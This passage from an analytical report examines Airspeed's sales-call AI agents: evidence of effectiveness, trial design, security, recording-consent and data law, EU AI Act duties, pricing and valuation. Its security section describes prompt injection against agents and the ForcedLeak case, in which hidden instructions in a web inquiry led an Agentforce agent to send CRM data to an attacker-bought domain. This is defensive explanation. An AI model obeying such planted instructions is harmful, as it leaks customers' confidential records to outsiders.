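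The time savings at Ascend are believable. Six to 12 hours is 15% to 30% of a 40-hour week. The reps may have estimated the hours generously, but software that fills in the fields would plainly remove much of that work. Glyphic's own account is more credible because it includes a small complaint. Ascend wanted new meeting notes added to the old ones, but the software replaced the old ones until the company fixed the setting.

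The shorter sales cycle is much harder to credit to the software. Much of those 96 days was presumably spent waiting for buyers to hold meetings, find money and review contracts, and faster data entry by the rep doesn't shorten those steps. Prompt follow-ups might shorten some of the waiting. Ascend could also have changed its prices, hired better reps or started selling to smaller customers during the same months. There is no group of similar reps who went without Glyphic, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of any such changes from the effect of the software.

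Companies also tend to buy sales software when sales are going badly. If Ascend's sales cycle was unusually long when it started looking for help, it would probably have become shorter anyway. And Glyphic chose which customers to write about. Even if the software had no effect on sales, some customers would have had a good year after buying it, and those are the ones likely to appear in a case study.

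Measurements of sales cycles can also mislead because they include only finished deals. Suppose half of a company's deals take 60 days and half take 132, for an average of 96. The company buys new software, and 100 days later a manager looks at the deals that reps have opened and won since then. All of them took 60 days, because the slow deals are still open. The average appears to have fallen by more than a third, although nothing has changed. Whether this affected the figures for Ascend or Enso Connect depends on how long after the purchase they were calculated.

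Enso Connect's 15% increase could easily be chance. At a company that wins 40 deals a quarter, a 15% increase is six more deals. The number would vary by about that much between quarters even if the sales team changed nothing.

### A trial that would measure deals won

Airspeed could answer the question with a randomized trial. An administrator can already turn an agent on or off for each user, so a customer could give the product to a random half of its reps and make the others wait six months. The trial should randomize reps rather than deals, because a rep who learned from Airspeed's coaching on one deal would use the lesson on deals that were supposed to go without help.

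Three groups would be more informative than two:

- **No Airspeed.** Reps take notes and update the CRM as they did before.
- **Records only.** Airspeed records calls, writes summaries and fills in CRM fields.
- **Records and agents.** Reps also get drafted follow-ups, warnings and handoff notes.

Comparing the first two groups would show the value of better records, and comparing the last two would test the effect of the "system of action", which none of Airspeed's customer stories shows separately.

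The main outcome should be deals won per rep, with revenue as a second measure. Win rate alone could mislead, because reps with more free time might open more doubtful deals and lose most of them. The data should come from signed contracts or invoices, since Airspeed can change the CRM in two of the groups. The company should follow every deal for the same period, such as nine months from the day a rep opened it, so that unfinished deals don't distort the results. It should also count every rep in their assigned group, even those who never use the product. Otherwise, the Airspeed groups would end up being made up of the keenest reps.

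Getting a large enough sample is the hard part. The table gives rough sample sizes for comparing two groups if reps normally win 20% of their deals, using the usual standards of 5% significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. It also assumes that each rep handles 30 deals and that the same rep's deals tend to have somewhat similar outcomes (a correlation of 0.05), which raises the required sample size by a factor of about 2.5.

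| Win rate with Airspeed | Deals needed if all were independent | Deals needed in practice | Reps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2,200 | 5,300 | 180 |
| 22% | 13,000 | 32,000 | 1,060 |

A rise from 20% to 22% is a 10% improvement, the same proportion as Javo's effect on revenue, and would be worth a lot to most companies. Hardly any mid-sized customer has 1,060 reps, but Airspeed has about 200 customers. If each had 20 reps, about a quarter of them would have enough for the trial, as long as each customer randomized its own reps so that the trial compared people who sell the same product. The third group would increase the number of reps needed by half.

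The trial would still have weaknesses. Reps would know which group they were in, and a manager who got useful warnings about one rep's deals might start asking better questions about everyone's. Randomizing whole teams would limit that spillover but require even more deals.

A single customer could run a much smaller trial on forgotten follow-ups, Liska's main complaint. If reps now send 60% of their follow-ups within a day of the call and an agent's drafts would raise that to 80%, about 160 calls would be enough to detect the difference. The customer could randomize calls instead of reps, because a draft for one call does little to speed up the next. Airspeed's call trigger can already require a tag, so if the customer could tag half of its calls at random before processing, the agent would draft follow-ups for those and leave the rest to the reps. Within a few weeks, the customer could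 check its outgoing emails to see whether Priya and her colleagues had sent the follow-ups.

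## Security and law for software that records calls and acts on them

Airspeed's agents read a lot of text from outside the customer's company, including emails, support tickets and transcripts of what outsiders say on calls. The language model receives this text in the same sequence as the agent's own instructions and cannot reliably distinguish the two. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in an email, ticket or web page so that the model treats it as instructions. Developers train models to ignore such text, which makes attacks harder, but an attacker can keep sending emails until one works.

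The possible damage depends on what else the agent can reach. If it can read only one email, the worst result is a misleading summary. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison warned about agents that have access to private data, read text from outsiders and can send information out, a combination he called the "lethal trifecta". An outsider's text can make such an agent look up confidential records and send them out. If the agent can also write to the CRM, the text can make it enter false data.

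Airspeed's agents have the first two ingredients. The third, a way to send data outside the company, is weaker because the agents deliver their results to colleagues. But when a user switches on web search, the search terms leave the company. A Slack message can also contain a link that sends data to an outsider when a colleague clicks it.

### ForcedLeak and the Salesloft Drift theft

In September 2025 the security company Noma disclosed a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents, and named it ForcedLeak. Many companies have a web form for sales inquiries that feeds straight into their CRM. Noma's researchers showed that instructions hidden in an inquiry could make an agent send CRM data to an outside address when an employee later asked it about that lead. Salesforce restricted where agents could send data, but one of the web addresses it trusted had expired, and the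 researchers bought it for about $5. They rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, and Salesforce fixed it before they published their findings.

A month before researchers demonstrated ForcedLeak, criminals broke into real companies' Salesforce accounts through Salesloft Drift, a chat tool for company websites. Many Drift users had connected it to Salesforce using an access token, a string of characters that lets one program into another without a password. The hackers stole these tokens and used them between 8 and 18 August 2025 to copy data from the accounts. Google's security researchers estimated that more than 700 organizations were affected, including the security companies Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks. The hackers then searched the stolen records for passwords and access keys that people had pasted into support cases.

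The attackers didn't need to fool a language model. Two-step login didn't stop them, because a token stands for a login that someone has already approved. In November 2025, Salesforce cut off apps made by Gainsight, a customer success company, after a similar incident that may have exposed more than 200 accounts.

For Airspeed's customers, the Drift theft is probably the more relevant of the two. Airspeed needs standing access to their CRMs, calendars and call platforms, and to any mailboxes that users connect. A thief who stole its tokens could therefore reach many customers at once, no matter how well Airspeed's agents resisted prompt injection. A customer can limit the damage by giving Airspeed's CRM account access only to the records and fields it needs, and by keeping passwords out of support tickets.

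### What read-only access prevents

Airspeed gives its agents read-only connections to tools such as Pylon. If a support ticket in Pylon contained hidden instructions to close other customers' tickets, the agent couldn't carry them out.

It could still read those tickets and include their contents in its answer. The Drift thieves did most of their damage by reading data, so a read-only rule alone would not have stopped them. The rule also doesn't cover write-back, which can copy what an outsider says on a call into the CRM.

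The rule also doesn't protect the agent's conclusions. If somebody at Harrow falsely writes in a ticket that Priya promised free installation, the handoff agent could list this as a commitment, even without a prompt injection. The best defense is for the note to give the source of each promise, so that a reader can see that this one came from Harrow's ticket and not from Priya's call.

A customer can also keep the parts of Willison's trifecta separate. Because agents inherit their owner's access, the customer can assign an agent that reads support tickets to a user who can't open private calls. Managers can leave web search off for questions about confidential deals and run their market research separately.

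### Airspeed's certifications and data terms

Companies that buy business software usually ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines how a supplier protects data. A Type 1 report covers the design of the supplier's controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over time, usually several months. Glyphic first announced a Type 1 report. Its *Where AI Takes Action* later advertised Type 2, along with compliance with GDPR, the European data protection law, and HIPAA, the US law on health records. Airspeed also lists role-based access and encryption of data in storage and in transit.

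The SOC 2 Type 2 report is the most useful of these because somebody outside the company tested the controls. Airspeed describes itself as compliant with GDPR and HIPAA, but much of that compliance depends on how the customer uses the product. Even a good SOC 2 report may contain little about prompt injection, since the standard predates AI agents and the auditor tests controls the supplier chose. A buyer should check which systems the report covers and which tests failed, if any, and ask separately whether anybody has tried to attack the agents.

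Airspeed says that it doesn't use customers' emails, transcripts or CRM entries to train "any models that benefit other customers". That wording would still allow it to train a model on one customer's data for that customer alone. In its guide for executives, Airspeed says more broadly that it doesn't train models on customer data. Its data processing agreement, the contract that covers personal data, limits it to processing that is necessary to provide the service. A buyer who wants the broader promise should get it written into the contract.

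Airspeed also argues that it is a "service provider" under the California Consumer Privacy Act, and that this status legally prohibits it from training shared models on customer data. That overstates the law, because California's regulations let a service provider use personal data internally to improve its services, within limits, and even offer the improved service to everyone. The contract therefore protects customers better than the legal status does. This has some practical importance because Glyphic described a goal of refining its language models "specifically for the sales context" in a customer story on MongoDB's site. Customers' conversations would be the obvious material for that, although Glyphic could do it without them.

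The data also passes through other companies, which European law calls subprocessors. Sacra reports that Airspeed divides work among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and MongoDB supplies the database. Priya's company should ask for a full list of subprocessors, including the country where each one stores data and for how long. Under GDPR, Airspeed must hold its subprocessors to the same data protection duties it has accepted, and tell customers before it adds or replaces one.

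### Consent to recording

US federal law lets anyone record a conversation if one participant agrees, and that can be the person recording. About a dozen states require everyone's agreement, at least for some conversations. *Recording consents*, a help page from the notetaker company MeetGeek, counts 13, but lists differ because some states treat phone calls and in-person conversations differently. California is the best-known example. In 2006 its highest court applied the state's law to calls between a brokerage's Georgia office and clients in California, so a sales rep in a state that requires only one participant's consent can't rely on that state's law alone.

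The California law lets a person sue for $5,000 per violation without proving financial loss. If 20 reps each recorded one Californian a week without proper consent, they would make 1,000 unlawful recordings in a 50-week year, and damages could in theory reach $5 million.

Airspeed's notetaker appears in the attendee list, but participants who can see it there haven't necessarily agreed to be recorded. The rival notetaker Fireflies warns its users that joining a call "may not meet consent laws" by itself. By default, a participant who objects has to remove the Fireflies bot, while in its opt-in setup one refusal out of five stops the recording. Reevo's *Understanding Recording Consent* makes the meeting's host responsible for telling everyone and getting consent. *Require explicit consent for Take Notes with Gemini, recordings, and transcripts* (2026) describes a Google Meet setting, off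 by default, that lets administrators require participants' consent before Google's own notes, recordings or transcripts begin.

Priya's simplest solution is to say in the calendar invitation that the call will be recorded, then ask for consent at the start so that the recording includes the exchange. Asking matters more at a dinner or site visit, where Airspeed's phone app can record and there is no attendee list where people could see that they are being recorded.

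Several lawsuits test whether the notetaker's supplier can also be liable:

- **Otter.** A class action filed in California in August 2025 alleges that Otter's notetaker recorded people who had no account with the company and hadn't agreed, and that Otter used the recordings to train its AI.
- **Fireflies.** A suit filed in Illinois in December 2025 alleges that Fireflies made voiceprints of meeting participants without the written consent that the state's biometric privacy law requires.
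- **Google.** In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who phoned companies such as Verizon objected to Google software that listened to the calls to help the companies' staff. In February 2025 a federal judge in California let the case proceed.

The *Ambriz* decision bears most directly on Airspeed. Google argued that it was only a tool of the companies people had called, like a tape recorder. The judge ruled that Google could count as a separate listener if it was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it did so. Other California judges have required evidence of actual use. Under the *Ambriz* reading, Airspeed's promise not to train shared models would help less than a technical setup that made such training impossible.

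The Illinois claim depends on how a product tells speakers apart. Matching words to whichever microphone is active doesn't require a voiceprint, but recognizing the same person's voice from one meeting to the next probably does. A customer with contacts in Illinois should ask Airspeed which method it uses.

MeetGeek warns that recording a call in Germany without everyone's consent can be a crime. It also groups Britain with the states that require all parties' consent, which is misleading because a British business can often record calls without consent if it tells people and has another lawful reason for using their data.

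### Duties under European and British data protection law

GDPR and UK GDPR divide responsibility between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data for the controller. If Priya's company sells in Europe, it is the controller of its sales calls and Airspeed is the processor. Airspeed also has its own duties under UK law because it operates from Britain. Glyphic's *Privacy Policy* (2022) for job applicants gave an address in Kent.

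The customer, as controller, has most of the legal duties. It needs a lawful basis for recording, which in sales is usually "legitimate interests", a test that weighs the business's reasons against the effect on the people recorded. It must tell those people what it collects, who receives it and how long it keeps it. Airspeed must follow the customer's instructions, keep the data secure and report a breach to the customer without undue delay. The customer then has 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

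Recording whole conversations makes these duties harder because people say things that nobody planned to collect. If Marta mentions that her CFO is away for cancer treatment, the transcript now contains health data about someone who wasn't on the call, and the law gives health data extra protection. No Custom Insight was set up to extract it, but an agent searching the transcripts can find it. Deleting recordings sooner would reduce this problem but leave agents less history to search.

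People can ask a company for a copy of their data and, in many cases, ask it to delete that data. Deletion is technically difficult for AI products because they often store the same call twice, as text and as vectors, which are lists of numbers that software uses to search by meaning. MongoDB says that Glyphic's engineers had struggled to keep deletions consistent across several systems before they put records and vectors into one database. That helps with Airspeed's copies, but Priya's company would still have to find the note in HubSpot, the message in Slack and any exported spreadsheets.

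Marketing emails have further rules, which would matter more if agents began to send them:

| Place | Can a company email a business contact without prior consent? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | A truthful subject line, a postal address and a way to opt out, which the sender must honor within 10 business days |
| United Kingdom | Yes for companies, usually no for sole traders | The sender must identify itself and stop if the person objects |
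| Germany | Usually no | A narrow exception covers existing customers |
| Canada | Only with express or implied consent | An existing business relationship can imply consent for a limited time |

The revised quote that Marta asked for poses little risk anywhere. An agent that started a campaign by itself would need each recipient's location, type of employer and opt-out history. Those facts come from the CRM, so an outdated record could make a campaign unlawful. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 raised the maximum fine for breaking the country's marketing rules from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

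### Scoring reps under the EU AI Act

Airspeed records Priya as well as Marta. After each call, it reads the transcript and rates Priya on a scorecard of skills, usually from 1 to 5. In Airspeed's example for the skill of finding out a buyer's problems, a rep who never asks about them gets 1, and a rep who uncovers several layers of problems and quantifies them gets 5. A manager can make one skill count twice as much as another. Each score comes with a written explanation and a link to the relevant moment in the recording.

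In one guide, Airspeed tells managers to present scores as "a development tool, not a punishment mechanism", but it also recommends filtering the scores by quarter and exporting them to Excel for performance reviews. A weekly summary names two or three reps who did unusually well or badly, and when asked, an agent can identify the reps who score lowest on setting next steps. These features make it easy to use the scores in decisions about pay and dismissal.

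Annex III of the EU AI Act lists uses of AI that the Act treats as high-risk. They include AI intended "to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers, which closely describes a scorecard. The Act exempts some minor uses on the list, such as narrow procedural tasks, but never a system that profiles people. Its definition of profiling, taken from GDPR, includes automated analysis of someone's performance at work. So Airspeed's scorecards are very probably high-risk when a customer uses them on staff in the EU, and Sacra mentions that Airspeed has published a case study from Germany.

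Airspeed, as the provider, will then have to manage the system's risks, document how it works, keep logs, allow for human oversight and show that it is accurate enough for its purpose. The customer will have to tell workers and their representatives about the system before using it, and assign a competent person to oversee it.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). According to National Law Review, the duties for Annex III systems, including those used in employment, now start on 2 December 2027. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time. That seems right for scorecards, because the amendment delayed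 the duties but kept scorecards on the Annex III list.

Some of the Act's deadlines did not change. The law firm Cobalt points out that the transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, except the duty to mark AI-generated content, which another firm, VdA, says the EU postponed to 2 December 2026. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Duty or ban | Status | Where it could affect Airspeed and its customers |
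|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring workers' emotions | In force since 2 February 2025 | Analysis of reps' voices |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | In force since 2 August 2026 | An agent that wrote to buyers by itself |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | In force since 2 December 2026, after a delay | Possibly emails that agents draft |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 | Scorecards |

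Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. This exemption may not help Airspeed for long, because it changes its product often.

Data protection law covers software that scores employees' sales calls. An employer in the EU or Britain that scores every call will usually have to assess the risks to its staff beforehand. It can't easily rely on their consent, because an employee may not feel free to refuse. GDPR also restricts decisions with serious effects that software makes alone, such as cutting an employee's bonus when their score falls below a certain level. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened that restriction but kept the right to have a person review the decision. In Germany, works councils, which represent employees, have a say over technology that can monitor staff.

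Fairness would be worth checking even without these laws. Airspeed advises managers to compare the scores with their own judgment for two to three weeks before showing them to reps. That can catch a vague rubric, but it may miss a bias that the managers share or that comes from the transcript. In a 2020 study, Koenecke and colleagues found that five companies' speech recognizers got 35% of words wrong for Black Americans and 19% for white Americans. Today's systems make far fewer errors, but if they still do worse on some accents, a rep could lose points for a question that the transcript garbled. A customer could test this by correcting a sample of transcripts by hand and scoring them again. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment also extends the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias.

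### Why the emotion ban depends on voice

The AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the ban covers only systems that use biometric data, meaning data from someone's physical or behavioral characteristics, such as their face or voice. Sentiment analysis of written text therefore falls outside it. This interpretation matches the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system", but the ban itself doesn't mention biometric data. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court could disagree.

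Suppose Priya says, "I've already explained this twice." If software labels her frustrated because of her rising pitch, it falls under the ban because it uses her voice. If it reaches the same conclusion from the transcript, it probably doesn't, although the effect on Priya could be the same. The reason for the distinction is partly scientific. The Act's preamble cites doubts about whether faces and voices reveal emotions reliably, since expression varies between cultures and situations. Text has similar problems, because sarcasm can look like praise in a transcript.

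Airspeed's scorecards use the transcript, which makes them less likely to fall under this ban. Airspeed's *Coaching* also describes measuring how fast reps talk and how much they listen, neither of which is an emotion. The sentiment features are less clear, because Airspeed's guide to agents lists "sentiment / engagement signals" for every call without explaining whether they come from words or from sound. A European customer should get a written answer, since the ban is already in force and the maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

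Marta's emotions come under different rules. The Commission's guidelines say that a call center may use voice analysis to detect customers' anger, for example to help its staff respond, but not to track its employees' emotions. Analyzing customers' emotions this way is still high-risk under Annex III, and the company has to tell them about it. Because a sales call includes both a customer and an employee, a tool that detected emotions from voices would have to exclude Priya's side of the recording.

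## How Airspeed earns money and what $20 million pays for

Airspeed negotiates its price with each customer. According to Sacra, it has no plan that a sales manager can buy online, and the software review site G2 lists the price as "Custom" on its page *Airspeed (formerly Glyphic)*. A buyer such as Priya's company would see a demonstration, agree terms with a salesperson and sign an order form covering a subscription and a separate setup fee. Sacra adds that Airspeed's terms limit how much capacity a customer can use and allow extra charges above the limit.

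GetApp lists a starting price of $750 per user but doesn't specify whether that is per month or per year. A team of 20 reps would pay $15,000 a year if the price is annual and $180,000 if it is monthly. The annual reading is far more likely, because at the monthly price 200 such customers would bring in $36 million a year, a lot for a company with about 30 employees.

The capacity limit matters more for agents than for call recording. A sales team knows roughly how many calls it makes, but switching one agent from generalized to individual output can increase its runs from one to 20. Before signing, Priya's company should find out whether the limit applies to calls, recorded hours or agent runs, and what each extra one costs.

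Airspeed hopes that customers will buy more over time. Sacra describes customers that start with call recording and CRM updates, then add coaching, forecasting and agents. Glyphic's job advertisement *Account Executive (New York)* uses the usual sales term for this, "land and expand".

### Setting up each customer

Airspeed also supplies an analyst who configures agents, matches extracted facts to the customer's CRM fields and adjusts the system to how the customer's team sells. For Priya's company, the analyst could set the budget field to overwrite old values, which would have prevented the $12,000 error in June. The analyst could also write a handoff prompt that lists every promise made on a call.

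Glyphic's *GTM Agentic Architect Lead*, an advertisement for a similar job, says that connecting the software is easy and that the hard part is working out how a customer's team is organized and what each person needs to know. The architect also builds working trials in a prospect's systems before the prospect signs, so Airspeed bears the cost if the prospect declines.

This service gives customers a reason to stay. After a year, Priya's managers would rely on fields, alerts and reports customized for their team, and a rival would have to rebuild them. But Airspeed's prompts are in plain English, so a departing customer could copy many of them into another product. The call history and the team's habits would be harder to move.

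The same service limits how fast Airspeed can grow, because each new customer takes an analyst's time. Suppose setup takes three weeks. An analyst who works 48 weeks a year could set up 16 customers, so adding 200 customers in a year would take 13 analysts. The architect job pays a base salary of $150,000 to $180,000. At the midpoint, each setup would cost about $10,000 in salary. That is two-thirds of the first year's revenue from a $15,000 contract, but only a fifth from a $50,000 contract. This helps explain why Airspeed charges for setup and looks for larger customers.

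RevGenius writes that an analyst is "embedded from day one", but with about 200 customers and 30 employees, Airspeed can't give every customer a full-time analyst. The architect it advertised for in New York was to be the company's first. More likely, each analyst looks after many customers, or only the larger customers get much attention.

Airspeed is trying to reduce the work. The architect has to turn every trial into a template for later deals, and the engineer described in the *Customer Engineer* advertisement has to turn repeated requests into reusable features. Airspeed also promises in that advertisement that its other engineers will spend less time "firefighting", so customer problems evidently take up some of their time now. If templates cut setup from three weeks to one, each analyst could handle 48 customers a year.

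### The cost of renting models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models Airspeed rents, usually charge by the token, with a higher price for text the model writes than for text it reads. With older kinds of software, serving one more user costs almost nothing, but every agent run adds to Airspeed's bill. Sacra expects these charges and the cost of the analysts to leave Airspeed with a lower gross margin than pure software companies. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service.

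The cost depends heavily on how much text an agent reads. Suppose a model costs $3 per million tokens read, leaving aside the cost of what it writes. Reading a one-hour call of 12,000 tokens once costs less than 4 cents. But suppose an agent checks each rep's deals once every weekday for a team of 20, or about 430 runs a month, and each rep has 60 recorded calls, as Priya does. The table compares two ways of building this agent.

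| What the agent reads in each run | Tokens per run | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 transcripts | 720,000 | $929 |
| Facts already extracted from the calls | 20,000 | $26 |

With the first design, a single agent would cost about $11,000 a year, which is most of a $15,000 contract. Airspeed therefore has a financial reason to make agents search rather than read everything, even when reading everything would give a better answer.

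Falling AI prices should lower Airspeed's costs. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $929 would fall to $71 in a year. To get the full saving, Airspeed would have to keep moving work to cheaper models and checking that they extract facts equally well. If it always used the newest and strongest models, its costs would fall more slowly.

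Growing use can also cancel out the saving. If monthly agent runs kept tripling every three months, as they nearly did in early 2026, they would rise 81-fold in a year. Even if the cost of each run fell 13-fold, the total bill would be about six times as high. Neither rate is likely to last a year, but the calculation shows why Airspeed needs capacity limits. However, those limits may lead customers who worry about extra charges to experiment less with agents.

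### What the growth figures measure

Mitchell reported the growth figures that Airspeed released with the funding round. All of them come from the company.

| Figure | What it measures | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue up fourfold in a year | The rate of growth | The starting amount, and how much came from one-off setup fees |
| 200 customers | Organizations that use Airspeed | Their size, what they pay, and whether free trials count |
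| 20 countries | Geographic spread | The revenue from each country |
| Thousands of custom agents, January to April 2026 | Customers' willingness to build agents | How many are still in use |
| Monthly runs nearly tripled, January to April 2026 | Activity | The number of runs in January, and whether anyone used the results |

The revenue figure is the most important and the hardest to interpret without a starting amount. Quadrupling revenue could mean growing from $250,000 to $1 million or from $2.5 million to $10 million. The second is much harder and would make Airspeed far more valuable.

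The customer count is also approximate. Airspeed gave it as "180+" on 20 May and two weeks later as 200, which The Next Web reported as "close to 200". It probably didn't win 20 customers in a fortnight. The advertisement for a customer engineer uses the new name but still has "100+", presumably copied from older text. If Airspeed had 100 customers a year before the round, its average revenue per customer must have doubled for total revenue to quadruple.

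The table illustrates the possible scale using two assumed average contract sizes. The smaller is GetApp's price for 20 reps, assuming that price is annual, and the larger is a guess at what a bigger customer might pay.

| Assumed average contract | Annual revenue from 200 customers | Revenue a year earlier, if it quadrupled |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $3 million | $750,000 |
| $50,000 | $10 million | $2.5 million |

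Fast growth can also hide lost customers. A company that starts the year with 50 customers, loses half of them and wins 175 new ones finishes with 200, the same as a company that keeps all 50 and wins 150. Investors check for this with net revenue retention, which is the amount last year's customers pay now divided by the amount they paid then. If ten customers each paid $15,000, and a year later one has left, three pay double and six pay the same, the figure is 120%.

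Airspeed tracks customer retention but hasn't published the figures. Glyphic's *Customer Success Manager* (2025), another job advertisement, makes the manager responsible for quarterly and annual targets for keeping customers and selling them more. The new investors have presumably seen the results.

Airspeed hasn't announced any profit figure either, but its British accounts contain some clues. CompTrack's *GLYPHIC AI LIMITED*, a page that republishes UK company filings, shows that the accounts filed in December 2025 put the company's net assets at £1.89 million, £1.12 million less than a year before. Judging by the next filing deadline, they cover the year to May 2025. The company sold no shares in that period, so the fall is a reasonable guide to its loss, which would be about £93,000 a month. (CompTrack also displays revenue of £142.3 million and 1,247 employees, which is plainly placeholder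 text.)

That is a small loss for a startup with 11 employees, the number given in the accounts. But the accounts may leave out a separate American company that employs the New York staff. The accounts also show liabilities of only £119,000. When customers pay for a year in advance, the payment for the remaining months counts as a liability, so Airspeed can't have received much money that way in Britain. Either customers paid in smaller installments, they paid an American company, or sales were still low.

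### What the investors paid

None of the announcements gave a valuation. If the share of the company that investors bought is known, the calculation is simple, because $20 million divided by that share gives the value of the whole company after the investment, known as the post-money valuation. Subtracting the $20 million gives the pre-money valuation. As an illustration:

| Share bought for $20 million | Post-money valuation | Pre-money valuation |
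|---|---|---|
| 15% | $133 million | $113 million |
| 25% | $80 million | $60 million |

The UK filings allow a closer estimate. The company issued new shares on 2 January and 24 March 2026, and CompTrack lists the total face value of the company's shares after each issue. If each share has a face value of a thousandth of a penny, which fits the other filings, there were 15,366,743 shares after the January issue and 18,664,197 after the March one. The investors bought 1,978,474 shares in January, at £2.809 each, and 3,297,454 in March.

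If the March shares cost the same, the two purchases came to £14.8 million, almost exactly the £14.9 million UKTN reported for the Series A. The investors would then own about 28% of the shares, and the company would be worth £52 million, or roughly $70 million. If employees' share options made up a tenth of all shares, the investors' stake would instead be about 25% and the valuation $78 million.

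Airspeed's $70 million valuation was about 23 times its annual revenue if that revenue was $3 million, and seven times if it was $10 million. Seven times revenue would be surprisingly low for a company that had just quadrupled its sales, so its revenue was probably closer to $3 million.

Thomas Rubens, the DN Capital partner who spoke for the firm in June, became a director on 2 January, the day of the first share issue. If both issues had the same price, the investors agreed to that price before agent runs tripled, so the June growth figures are better seen as a sign of how the investment has gone since then than as the reason for it.

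Glyphic announced the pre-seed round in June 2023, but here too, the filings show that investors had bought most of the shares earlier, in July 2022, for £1.323 each. By January 2026, the share price had slightly more than doubled. Liska and Agrawal seem to have had five million shares each, so if they haven't sold any, they still own a little over half of the company between them, not counting options.

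### Other Series A rounds and other DeepMind founders

Airspeed's round was larger than usual but not exceptional. Simplify, a job-search site, puts a typical Series A at $15 million, on a scale from $8.2 million to $30 million. It doesn't date those figures or explain which companies they cover, so they are only a rough guide to the market in 2026.

Other founders from DeepMind have raised or sought far more than Airspeed. *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026) describes a company that three researchers had founded the month before. They had worked on world models, AI systems that simulate how the physical world behaves. The Financial Times put Emulate's proposed pre-money valuation at $3.7 billion and Bloomberg at $3 billion, and the terms were not final in September. In April 2026 David Silver, another former DeepMind scientist,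 raised $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence at a $5.1 billion valuation.

Silver's round was 55 times the size of Airspeed's, but the companies need money for different things. Training new kinds of models takes enormous computing power long before there is anything to sell. Airspeed rents models that other companies have already paid to train, and it had customers before its Series A. Its investors are betting on an ordinary software business with unusually qualified founders. They don't need a scientific breakthrough to get their money back, though they stand to gain less than Emulate's investors would from one.

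### Hiring and the next round

Airspeed will spend much of its $20 million on staff, since its growth depends on having people to sell the product and set it up. The account executive job in New York pays $125,000 to $140,000 a year. The job advertisement *Full-Time Recruiter* is for the company's first in-house recruiter, who will focus on hiring sales and customer success staff.

Suppose Airspeed expands to 50 people and each costs $200,000 a year, including offices and a share of the model bill. It would then spend $10 million a year. With annual revenue of $3 million, it would lose $7 million a year, and the $20 million would last nearly three years. With annual revenue of $10 million, it would break even. Startups usually look for new funding well before their money runs out, so Airspeed could be talking to investors again in 2027.

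They may be harder to persuade by then. The Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026, to about 12% below its October record, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* in The Next Web. It was slightly lower on 4 December. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. Reuters (2026) reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and data center delays.

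Airspeed is privately held and received its money months before the fall, so it has time to wait. Data center delays matter less to it than to chipmakers, although a shortage of computing power could slow the decline in model prices. Doubts about returns threaten it more directly, because customers could cut their AI budgets and ask for stronger evidence than Airspeed's case studies.

The share prices of public companies also affect what investors will pay for private ones, usually after a delay. If Airspeed had $3 million in revenue in mid-2026 and its next investors would pay only ten times revenue, it would need $7 million in revenue to match its $70 million valuation. Another year of fourfold growth would bring revenue to $12 million and the valuation to $120 million. If revenue only doubled, to $6 million, the valuation would fall to $60 million.

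## Competitors and the platforms Airspeed depends on

Airspeed depends on some of its competitors. Its agents need data from Salesforce or HubSpot, which both sell their own agents, and run on models from AI labs that have started selling agents for office work. Airspeed also competes with companies that began with call analysis, new kinds of CRM, cold email or cheap meeting notes. Most of these competitors have raised or earned far more money than Airspeed.

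### Call-analysis and forecasting suites

Gong is the largest company that, like Airspeed, started with recordings of sales calls. Gong (2026) announced in May that its annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of its current subscriptions, had passed $500 million and was growing by more than 55% a year. Globes' *Gong ARR exceeds $500m calming AI fears* notes that ARR is not an accounting figure, but adds that Gong had reported ARR of $300 million in March 2025, which fits the claimed growth.

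Gong has about 5,000 customers and earns roughly $100,000 a year from each, probably several times what Airspeed earns per customer. Gong also reported "more than 5,000" customers in November (Lagonsin, 2026, *Gong adds ex-Monday.com executives to senior leadership*), so much of its growth may come from selling more to existing customers, half of whom use several of its products.

Those products now cover outreach emails, forecasts and training for reps. In September Gong (2026) added Gong Enrich, which supplies extra sales data. Gong's main advantage is a decade of customer conversations, which it uses to train its own models. Sacra thinks Gong's weakness is that it focuses on analytics and dashboards rather than carrying out work, a gap Airspeed wants to fill. Gong is closing that gap by selling agents too, and credits them with raising response rates at Uber for Business by 32%. Like Ascend's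 shorter sales cycle, that figure has no comparison group.

Clari, which makes forecasting software, and Salesloft, which runs sequences of sales emails and calls, completed a merger in December 2025. Forrester's *Clari-Salesloft Merger* put their combined ARR at about $450 million and their customer count at more than 5,000. destinationCRM's *Clari + Salesloft* describes the result as "a single system of action". Liska used the same phrase in May 2026 to describe what revenue teams lacked, so it no longer sets Airspeed apart.

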